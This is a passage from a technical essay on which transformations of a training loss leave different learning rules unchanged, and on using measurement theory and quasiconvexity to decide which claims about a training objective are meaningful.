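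Losses that are equivalent under gradient flow can also behave differently when training is noisy. Under the two-minimum loss L, the two basins are equally likely in the long run. Under M, the right minimum is lower by 5, which favours it by a factor of exp(5/T). But M is also steeper there, so the region of low loss is smaller, by a factor of about 16 in area at low temperature. At T = 0.5, the two effects together give odds of more than 1,000 to 1 for the right basin. *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* (2017) derives this trade-off in general, with depth mattering more relative to width as the temperature falls.

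The long run can take a very long time to reach, because the typical time to cross a barrier of height ΔL grows roughly as exp(ΔL/T). Leaving the left basin means climbing by 1, which at T = 0.05 gives a factor of exp(20), or about 500 million. In a run much shorter than the crossing time, the starting basin would still determine the outcome, and the depth of the other minimum would be irrelevant.

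### Minibatch noise

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) also has noise, but it comes from the minibatch gradients. Multiplying the loss by a also multiplies this noise by a, which has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by a. In simple models, the temperature is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, so doubling the loss doubles the effective temperature and the run spreads out more. With injected noise at a fixed T, doubling the loss instead halves the effective temperature, and the run concentrates more tightly around the minima.

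The comparison with a temperature requires noise of equal strength in every direction and at every point. *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* and *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) both obtain an exponential distribution from SGD by assuming such noise. Without this assumption, the long-run probability need not be a function of the loss. On the quadratic, if the noise variance is four times as large in the y direction as in the x direction, the long-run density depends on x² + y². The points (2, 0) and (0, 1) both have L = 2, but the density is higher at (0, 1).

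Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, define a potential Φ so that the long-run density of SGD is proportional to exp(−Φ/T). Under an assumption about the part of the motion that Φ does not explain, they prove that Φ equals the loss only if the noise is the same in every direction and at every point. In small image-classification networks, they found that the noise was confined almost entirely to between 0.3 and 2 percent of the available directions. They also found slow, repeating components in the late movements of one small network, as their theory predicts. These networks are tiny by current standards, but their noise is so uneven that treating it as equal in all directions is a poor approximation.

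Noise that varies with position changes even the form of the distribution. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) works out a one-parameter case with a quadratic loss and noise whose variance is also quadratic. If both are centred on zero, the density is

P(v) ∝ (αv² + c)^(−1 − b/(2αT))

where bv² is the loss up to a constant, and αv² + c sets the variance of the noise. The density falls as a power of v instead of exponentially in v², so large excursions are much more common than exp(−L/T) would suggest. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026) finds that position-dependent noise also shifts the long-run distribution of a sampling method related to Langevin dynamics, and rescales the gradients to reduce the error.

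At the opposite extreme, a model can fit every training example exactly. Each example's gradient is then zero at the minimum, so the noise vanishes there. In the experiments of *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026), SGD on data without random label errors converged to the correct value, while Langevin noise kept the parameters spread around it.

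### Transformations permitted by each rule

In the table, b is any constant, a is positive, and f has a positive derivative unless otherwise noted. For the two noisy rules, the entries refer to the long-run distribution instead of the path.

| Learning rule | Equivalent losses, with all settings unchanged | Further equivalent losses, with a changed setting |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | f(L) | none needed |
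| Gradient descent, fixed learning rate | L + b | f(L), with the learning rate divided by f′(L) |
| Gradient descent, lowest point on each line | f(L) | none needed |
| Heavy ball with friction | L + b | aL + b, with the friction multiplied by √a |
| Momentum, small-step limit with β fixed | f(L) | none needed |
| Newton's method, full steps | aL + b | f(L), with the step multiplied by 1/k |
| Adam with ε = 0 | aL + b; f(L) approximately, if f′(L) changes slowly | none in general |
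| Rank-based evolution strategies | f(L), for any strictly increasing f | none needed |
| Injected noise at temperature T | L + b | aL + b, with T multiplied by a |
| Minibatch noise | L + b | aL + b, with the learning rate divided by a |

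## Which claims about a training objective are invariant, and what the objective then is

If many losses produce the same training, a claim about "the loss" can be true of some and false of others. Suppose a language model's cross-entropy falls by half, from 4 to 2. If the entropy of the data is 1.5, the KL divergence falls by 80 percent in the same run, from 2.5 to 0.5, although both losses have the same gradients. Measurement theory, the study of how numbers represent relations among things, has a test for claims like this.

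### The meaningfulness test

In the 1940s the psychophysicist S. S. Stevens sorted measurement scales into types. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, what distinguishes the types is the set of transformations that each scale can undergo without losing empirical information:

| Scale | Permitted transformations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any increasing function | Mohs scale of mineral hardness |
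| Interval | ax + b, with a > 0 | temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | ax, with a > 0 | mass in kilograms |
| Absolute | none | probability |

A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is on an interval scale, whereas a loss under gradient flow is on an ordinal scale if all its level sets are connected.

Patrick Suppes (1959), in *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic*, applied the idea to whole statements. He proposed that a statement about measured quantities is empirically meaningful only if its truth value stays the same under every transformation appropriate to those quantities. "The mass of the sun is greater than 10⁶" does not meet this condition because it has no truth value until someone specifies a unit, whereas "The mass of the sun is at least ten times that of the earth" is true in every unit.

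*Basic Measurement Theory* illustrates the test with temperatures. If the maximum is 100 °F one day and 110 °F the next, the second is 1.10 times the first in Fahrenheit but 1.15 times in Celsius. If the maxima on three successive days are 60, 79 and 99 °F, the first rise is 0.95 times the second on both scales. The test applies to the whole statement, not to the arithmetic inside it. The claim that two days' maxima add up to more than a third day's fails, but the claim that the average maximum was higher in January than in February passes, although it also involves adding temperatures.

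Ordinal scales rule out more claims. Suppes imagines a psychologist whose test scores only rank people by ability. A child of 7 scores 3 and a child of 12 scores 7, so the older child has more points per year of age. Changing the 3 to a 6 keeps the ranking of scores but reverses this comparison. If only the order of the losses matters, comparisons of loss divided by the cost of training can be reversed in the same way.

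Suppes also found that meaningful truths can imply a meaningless statement. To adapt his example to losses, suppose that all of a project's runs end at the same parameters. If two runs end at the same parameters and one has a final loss of 2, so does the other. Together these truths imply that if any run has a final loss of 2, they all do. This conclusion is meaningless by Suppes's criterion, which considers every possible situation, including one where the project has just two runs, with final losses of 2 and 3. The conclusion is false there, but doubling the losses makes it true, because no run then has a final loss of 2.

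The difficulty disappears if we apply the test to one training problem at a time. If some statements hold for every loss in a class, then anything that follows logically from them does too.

The result still depends on which transformations are permitted. *Basic Measurement Theory* argues that if the choice of Fahrenheit were not arbitrary, some meteorological experiment would distinguish it from Celsius and so reduce the set of permitted transformations. Such an experiment is absurd for temperature but not for losses, because tripling a loss at a fixed learning rate changes the path gradient descent takes.

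### Which claims pass

For gradient flow, three classes of losses are worth separating. The largest contains every loss with the same paths as L, including losses that apply a different increasing function on each branch. A smaller class contains f(L) for a single f, and the smallest contains only positive affine transformations of L. In the table, f is twice differentiable with a positive derivative, and "yes" means that the claim has the same truth value for every loss in the class.

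| Claim | Same paths | f(L), one f | aL + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| A given point is a saddle | yes | yes | yes |
| A given start leads to a given minimum | yes | yes | yes |
| At a minimum, the loss curves 4 times as much along x as along y | yes | yes | yes |
| The loss never rises and then falls along a straight line | yes | yes | yes |
| One of two separate minima is lower | no | yes | yes |
| Recipe A has a lower median final loss than recipe B | no | yes | yes |
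| Recipe A has a lower mean final loss than recipe B | no | no | yes |
| Most of the improvement came before a given point | no | no | yes |
| The loss is convex | no | no | yes |
| The loss halved | no | no | no |
| The largest curvature at a minimum is 8 | no | no | no |

The claim about most of the improvement can change a great deal. On the quadratic (x² + 4y²)/2, a run from (1, 1) has made 95 percent of its total improvement by (0.5, 0.0625), but only 25 percent if improvement is measured by the tenth root of the loss. Along a single run, a suitable f can turn a steady decline into a sudden drop or the reverse, so the shape of a loss curve depends on how the loss is written, although the order of the values along it does not.

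The ranking of recipes by mean loss over runs can also change under an increasing transformation f. Suppose that recipe A ends with losses of 1, 1 and 4 from three starting points, and recipe B with 1.9 each time. B has the lower mean loss, 1.9 against 2, but A has the lower mean log loss, 0.46 against 0.64. A has the lower median loss, 1 against 1.9, and this ordering stays the same under every increasing f.

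Researchers can also apply f only when they report results, without changing the training. The claim "A reached B's final loss in half as many steps" remains true if they apply the same f to the recorded losses of both runs. It may become false if they train on f(L), because that also changes the timing.

### Sharpness

The table oversimplifies sharpness, the largest curvature at a minimum. In the notation used for Newton's method, the second-derivative matrix of f(L) is f′(L)·H + f″(L)·ggᵀ. At a critical point the gradient g is zero, so the transformation multiplies every curvature by f′(L) and preserves their ratios. Elsewhere the second term can change the ratios. For example, at (1, 0) the quadratic has curvatures 1 and 4 along the axes, while its square has 3 and 4.

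If two minima have equal losses, applying a single f to the loss preserves the ratio of their curvatures, since f′(L) is the same at both. In the two-factor model with loss (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2, the curvature across the valley at each minimum is w₁² + w₂², which is 2 at (1, 1) and 4.25 at (2, 0.5). Every twice continuously differentiable loss with the same paths gives the same ratio between these two values, because a continuous curve of minima joins the points. No such curve joins the minima in the two-minimum example, so the ratio can change. The two minima have the same curvatures under L, but under M, which has the same paths and a deeper right-hand minimum, the right one is 16 times as sharp.

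The points (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) also multiply the input by the same overall factor, so the model computes the same function at both points despite the difference in sharpness. *Basic Measurement Theory* notes that its test may be necessary but not sufficient for meaningfulness, since a science can also require statements to hold in other coordinate systems. Ratios of curvatures would fail that requirement. Replacing x with u = x/2 turns the quadratic into 2u² + 2y² and changes the ratio from 4 to 1. Plain gradient flow does not permit this substitution, because the substitution changes the paths.

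### Quasiconvexity

A loss is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line segment between any two points on it, so convexity depends on the magnitudes of the loss values. Quasiconvexity is the ordinal counterpart. *Structure-Preserving Neural Approximation of Convex, Semiconvex, and Quasiconvex Functions* (Park and Kim, 2026) defines a function as quasiconvex if its value at any point between x and y is at most the larger of its values at x and y. Equivalently, the set of points where the function is at or below a given value, called a sublevel set, is always convex, meaning that it contains the straight segment between any two of its points.

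An increasing transformation relabels the sublevel sets without changing them, so it preserves quasiconvexity. *A Rockafellar theorem for cyclically quasi-monotone maps* (2025) shows that lower semicontinuous quasiconvex functions correspond one to one with suitably nested families of closed convex sets, if functions with the same sublevel sets are treated as the same function.

*Quasiconvex Programming* also describes a quasiconvex function as one that has a single valley along any straight line. For a differentiable loss, this means its slope along the line never goes from positive to negative. Multiplying the gradient by a positive factor, even one that varies from place to place, cannot change the sign of that slope. Gradient-flow paths therefore determine whether a loss is quasiconvex.

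A run on a quasiconvex loss never moves away from any point with a lower loss, because the gradient is perpendicular to the edge of a convex region that contains that point. But a quasiconvex loss can have critical points that are not minima, such as x = 0 for the loss x³, and a run can get stuck there.

A loss that is not convex may only need relabelling. The loss log(1 + x²) curves downward beyond x = 1, but its exponential, 1 + x², is convex and has the same paths. Park and Kim give a test for twice differentiable quasiconvex functions. A suitable transformation with a positive derivative exists exactly when some continuous function μ of the loss value makes the matrix

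H + μ(L)·ggᵀ

have no negative eigenvalues anywhere. The slope of the transformation is then the exponential of the integral of μ. For log(1 + x²), the constant μ = 1/2 works and gives √(1 + x²), up to a positive affine transformation.

Economists met the problem early, because a consumer's preferences determine only the level sets of utility. In *Sulle stratificazioni convesse*, the mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that nested convex regions are not always the level regions of some concave utility, as he observed economists generally assumed. He called such functions convex, the reverse of modern usage.

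One of his counterexamples is a cone-shaped hill with circular horizontal sections and an infinite series of ever smaller notches in one stretch of its profile. Relabelling the heights can repair one notch, but only by making everything below it four times as tall. Repairing them all would make the hill infinitely tall before it reached the lower part of the cone.

De Finetti also claimed that bounded first and second derivatives guarantee a solution, using the transformation −exp(−λφ) with a large enough λ. These conditions are not sufficient. On the square where x is between 1 and 2 and y is between 0 and 1, y/x has bounded derivatives, and its level sets are straight lines fanning out from the origin. The determinant of the matrix in Park and Kim's test is −1/x⁴ for every μ, so the matrix has one negative and one positive eigenvalue. Therefore, no smooth transformation with a positive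 derivative makes y/x convex or concave. The function changes more slowly where the lines are further apart, and a transformation cannot correct this because it multiplies the rate of change by the same factor everywhere along a given line.

Werner Fenchel asked in 1953 when an increasing transformation can turn a quasiconcave function, the negative of a quasiconvex one, into a concave function. After many partial answers, *Concavifying the Quasiconcave* (Connell and Rasmusen, 2017) gives necessary and sufficient conditions. *A Pedagogical Example of Non-concavifiable Preferences* (Schummer, 1998) describes smooth preferences with strictly convex level regions that no concave utility represents, though Schummer calls his argument non-rigorous.

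Park and Kim prove that if a sufficiently smooth function of d inputs has a hidden convex function, a network with roughly ε⁻ᵈ parameters can approximate the function and its gradient to within ε. For quasiconvex functions in general, their bound on the number of parameters grows as ε⁻⁽ᵈ⁺¹⁾ and covers only the function's values.

De Finetti's work also shows how to get from an ordinal scale to an interval scale without lotteries. If any concave function has the given level regions, then there is a least concave one, unique up to a positive affine transformation, and all the others are increasing concave functions of it. Negating these functions gives a least convex loss. For a quadratic loss L, this is √(2L), which rises at a constant rate along every ray from the minimum. Requiring the loss to be least convex would therefore determine it up to zero point and unit, but the result would not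 be the loss originally written down.

Neural network losses are usually not quasiconvex. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, leaves the network's outputs unchanged but moves it to another point in parameter space. Halfway between the two points, the units are identical, so the network in effect has one unit fewer. If it needed both units to reach its original loss, the loss at the midpoint is higher than at either end. Increasing transformations preserve this ordering, so none of them can make the loss convex. Non-convexity alone can depend on how the loss is written. For example, log(1 + x²) is not convex, but its exponential, 1 + x², is.

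### The objective as the whole class

On one view, the objective is the whole equivalence class rather than any single function in it. Suppose a function counts as a training objective only because of its effect on training. Under gradient flow, all losses with the same paths have the same effect, apart from timing. If timing is also irrelevant, these losses differ only in notation, like a weight given in pounds or in grams.

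Suppes takes this attitude to mass. He prefers a language of physics without units and points to Newton, who stated his second law as a proportion. Treated the same way, a training objective would be a collection of level-set pieces with a partial order and no numbers.

In the two-minimum example, the class contains L, under which the minima tie; M, under which the right one is lower; and a third loss, under which the left one is lower. On this view, the objective includes only the fact that training that starts on the left leads to one minimum and training that starts on the right leads to the other. Training does not aim at the lower minimum, because the objective does not specify which one is lower.

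But people also use an objective to judge the outcome of training. When engineers say that a run got stuck in a poor minimum, they are ranking that minimum against others the run never approached. If the program computes M and a run ends on the left, the class gives no basis for saying that the run fell short.

Someone who holds this view can reply that the ranking belongs to a larger procedure. Many projects train from several starting points and keep the model with the lowest final loss. With M, they would keep the right-hand model whenever any run reached it, so the choice between L and M would affect which model is kept. For this procedure, the class shrinks to f(L) with a single f. This is a good reply, but it makes the objective depend on whether choosing among finished runs counts as part of training.

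### The loss in the code

It may seem more natural to say that the objective is the function the designers chose and the program computes. A process can have one function as its objective even if it would have gone the same way with another, just as someone can be heading for the station on a road that also leads to the museum. This view assumes that a function can be the objective because it was chosen and computed, and not only because of its effects.

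If the program computes M, the right-hand minimum is the lower one, and reaching it is the goal of training. A run that ends on the left has failed. Its path did not depend on the depth of the right-hand minimum, but that only explains why it failed. This matches how engineers talk about local minima.

But the function the code computes can differ from the one its designers intended. In flow matching, for example, the program computes the intended loss plus a constant. In language-model training, the program computes the loss on one minibatch at a time and may never compute the average over all the data.

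People who settle on one function often do so for convenience. In a standard model of choices between pairs, discussed in *Basic Measurement Theory*, a beats b with probability v(a)/(v(a) + v(b)). If a wins 80 percent of the time, a could have the value 4 and b the value 1. Another formula describes the same choices by the difference between the logarithms of these values, 1.39 and 0, and adding 10 to both logarithms leaves the probability unchanged. *Basic Measurement Theory* gives six such formulas, some leading to ratio scales and others to interval or difference scales. It holds that the choice among them can rest "only on considerations of computational convenience", although it advises against adding parameters without a reason.

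The intended and computed losses in flow matching differ by a constant, so whichever minimum is lower under one is also lower under the other. It would be enough to weaken the answer slightly and say that the objective is the written loss up to a constant, or up to a positive affine transformation.

There is also a principled reason to prefer these versions to other functions of L, which is that the loss is an average over examples, and in general only its positive affine transformations are still averages of separate terms for each example. This matters little under gradient flow, which depends only on the total gradient and not on how the loss is divided into parts. It matters more when training uses minibatches, because the average of f(L_B) over batches generally has a different minimum from f(L).

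*Basic Measurement Theory* notes that once someone specifies Fahrenheit, a statement about the ratio of two temperatures becomes true or false, but only relative to an arbitrary choice of units. "The cross-entropy halved" is likewise a definite claim whose truth depends on the choice of loss. The encyclopedia entry *Measurement and Measurement Theory* remarks that science has little use for observational statements whose truth depends on the choice of scale. Engineers do use them, such as when comparing a run with an earlier one on the same loss, but they have to report which loss they used along with the number.

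### The objective as what the learning rule distinguishes

The learning rule may determine which differences between losses are real. Like the class answer, this one assumes that only effects on training matter, but it considers effects under the rule in use instead of under gradient flow. It applies the reasoning behind the imaginary meteorological experiment by treating each learning rule as an experiment that can distinguish some losses from others. Rizza (2025) complains that recent philosophy has cut measurement theory off from the scientific work that motivates it. For losses, that work is the study of learning rules.

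Whether training aims at the lower minimum depends on the rule. The difference between L and M does not affect gradient flow. Under M, an evolution strategy that samples both basins favours the right one. Injected noise can also favour it in the long run, but at a low temperature a run may never leave its starting basin. The degree to which training aims at the lower minimum therefore depends on the noise and the length of the run.

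Taken literally, this means the objective changes whenever a setting does, but an engineer who halves the learning rate partway through a run has not given the model a new objective. The natural fix is to count two losses as equivalent if adjusting the settings can make up for the difference between them. For example, a loss and its double are equivalent under gradient descent, because halving the learning rate for the doubled loss produces the same updates.

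A more serious problem is that a learning rule can favour something other than low loss. On the quadratic, noise that is stronger in the y direction can make the long-run density depend on x² + y² instead of L. One could call x² + y² the effective objective, but it would only summarise where runs spend their time. Explaining why they spend it there requires the loss, the noise and the learning rule together.

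The answer also resembles operationalism, the view that measuring procedures give a quantity its meaning. Greaves argues that neither operationalism nor primitivism, the rival view she discusses, is tenable as a general account of how a term gets its content. If she is right, the learning rule alone cannot determine what "objective" means. It can still determine which claims about a loss make a difference to training, and for the two-minimum example that is more informative than either of the previous answers.

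### No fact that selects one function

Greaves's claim that "well-being" had no determinate scale suggests a fourth answer, since an argument of the same form applies to training objectives. The behaviour of training, the code and the designers' intentions may each fit more than one function. If nothing else could decide between these functions, the phrase "the objective of this training run" does not pick out any one of them.

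This is close to the class answer, but there the phrase names one thing, a set of functions, whereas here it refers indeterminately to each function in the set. A claim about the objective is true if it holds for all of these functions and false if it holds for none. In the two-minimum example, "the right minimum is lower" is neither true nor false, but "the right minimum is lower or it is not" is true because it holds for every function. Suppes found a similar result for masses somewhat paradoxical, since a statement and its negation can both be meaningless while "one or the other" is always true. He then explored a logic with three values, for truth, falsity and meaninglessness.

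The program does compute a particular function, M. If it prints −5 at the right minimum and 0 at the left, one could object that this fact selects M as the objective, but it is indeterminate whether "objective" means the function the program computes. Anyone can stipulate that it does, just as Harsanyi could stipulate a scale for well-being.

A drawback of this reply is that it makes the disagreement largely verbal. Greaves accepts this in her own case and calls the criticism of Harsanyi "a semantic storm in a teacup". People with different views of the training objective can likewise agree on every path, arrival time and printed loss, but still disagree about whether a run that ends in the higher minimum has failed at its objective. No further measurement of the run would settle that disagreement.

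### Following a gradient without having a goal

One could also deny that gradient flow has a goal at all. The flow depends only on the slope at the current point, so a run on M from (−1, 0.5) goes to the left minimum whether the right one is lower by 5 or by 500. A person with a map who wanted to reach the lowest point would climb over the saddle. If having a goal requires acting differently when the goal lies elsewhere, this run does not have the lowest point as its goal.

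However, a run does have one feature that people associate with goals. If something pushes the parameters off their path, they still reach the same minimum, as long as the push leaves them in the same basin. People say that a thermostat has a target temperature for a similar reason. The comparison supports the modest claim that each run is directed at the minimum of its own basin. This claim holds for every loss with the same paths, so it does not require choosing among them, but it does not extend to the global minimum.

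The analysis above does not settle whether a trained network has goals, or which ones. That depends on how the network behaves and what it computes, and replacing L with f(L) along the same path changes neither at any point. The training program computes the loss from the network's outputs, and the equation dθ/dt = −∇L does not require the network to represent the loss or to favour lower values of it. A network can learn to predict the next word well without containing anything that ranks parameter settings by cross-entropy.
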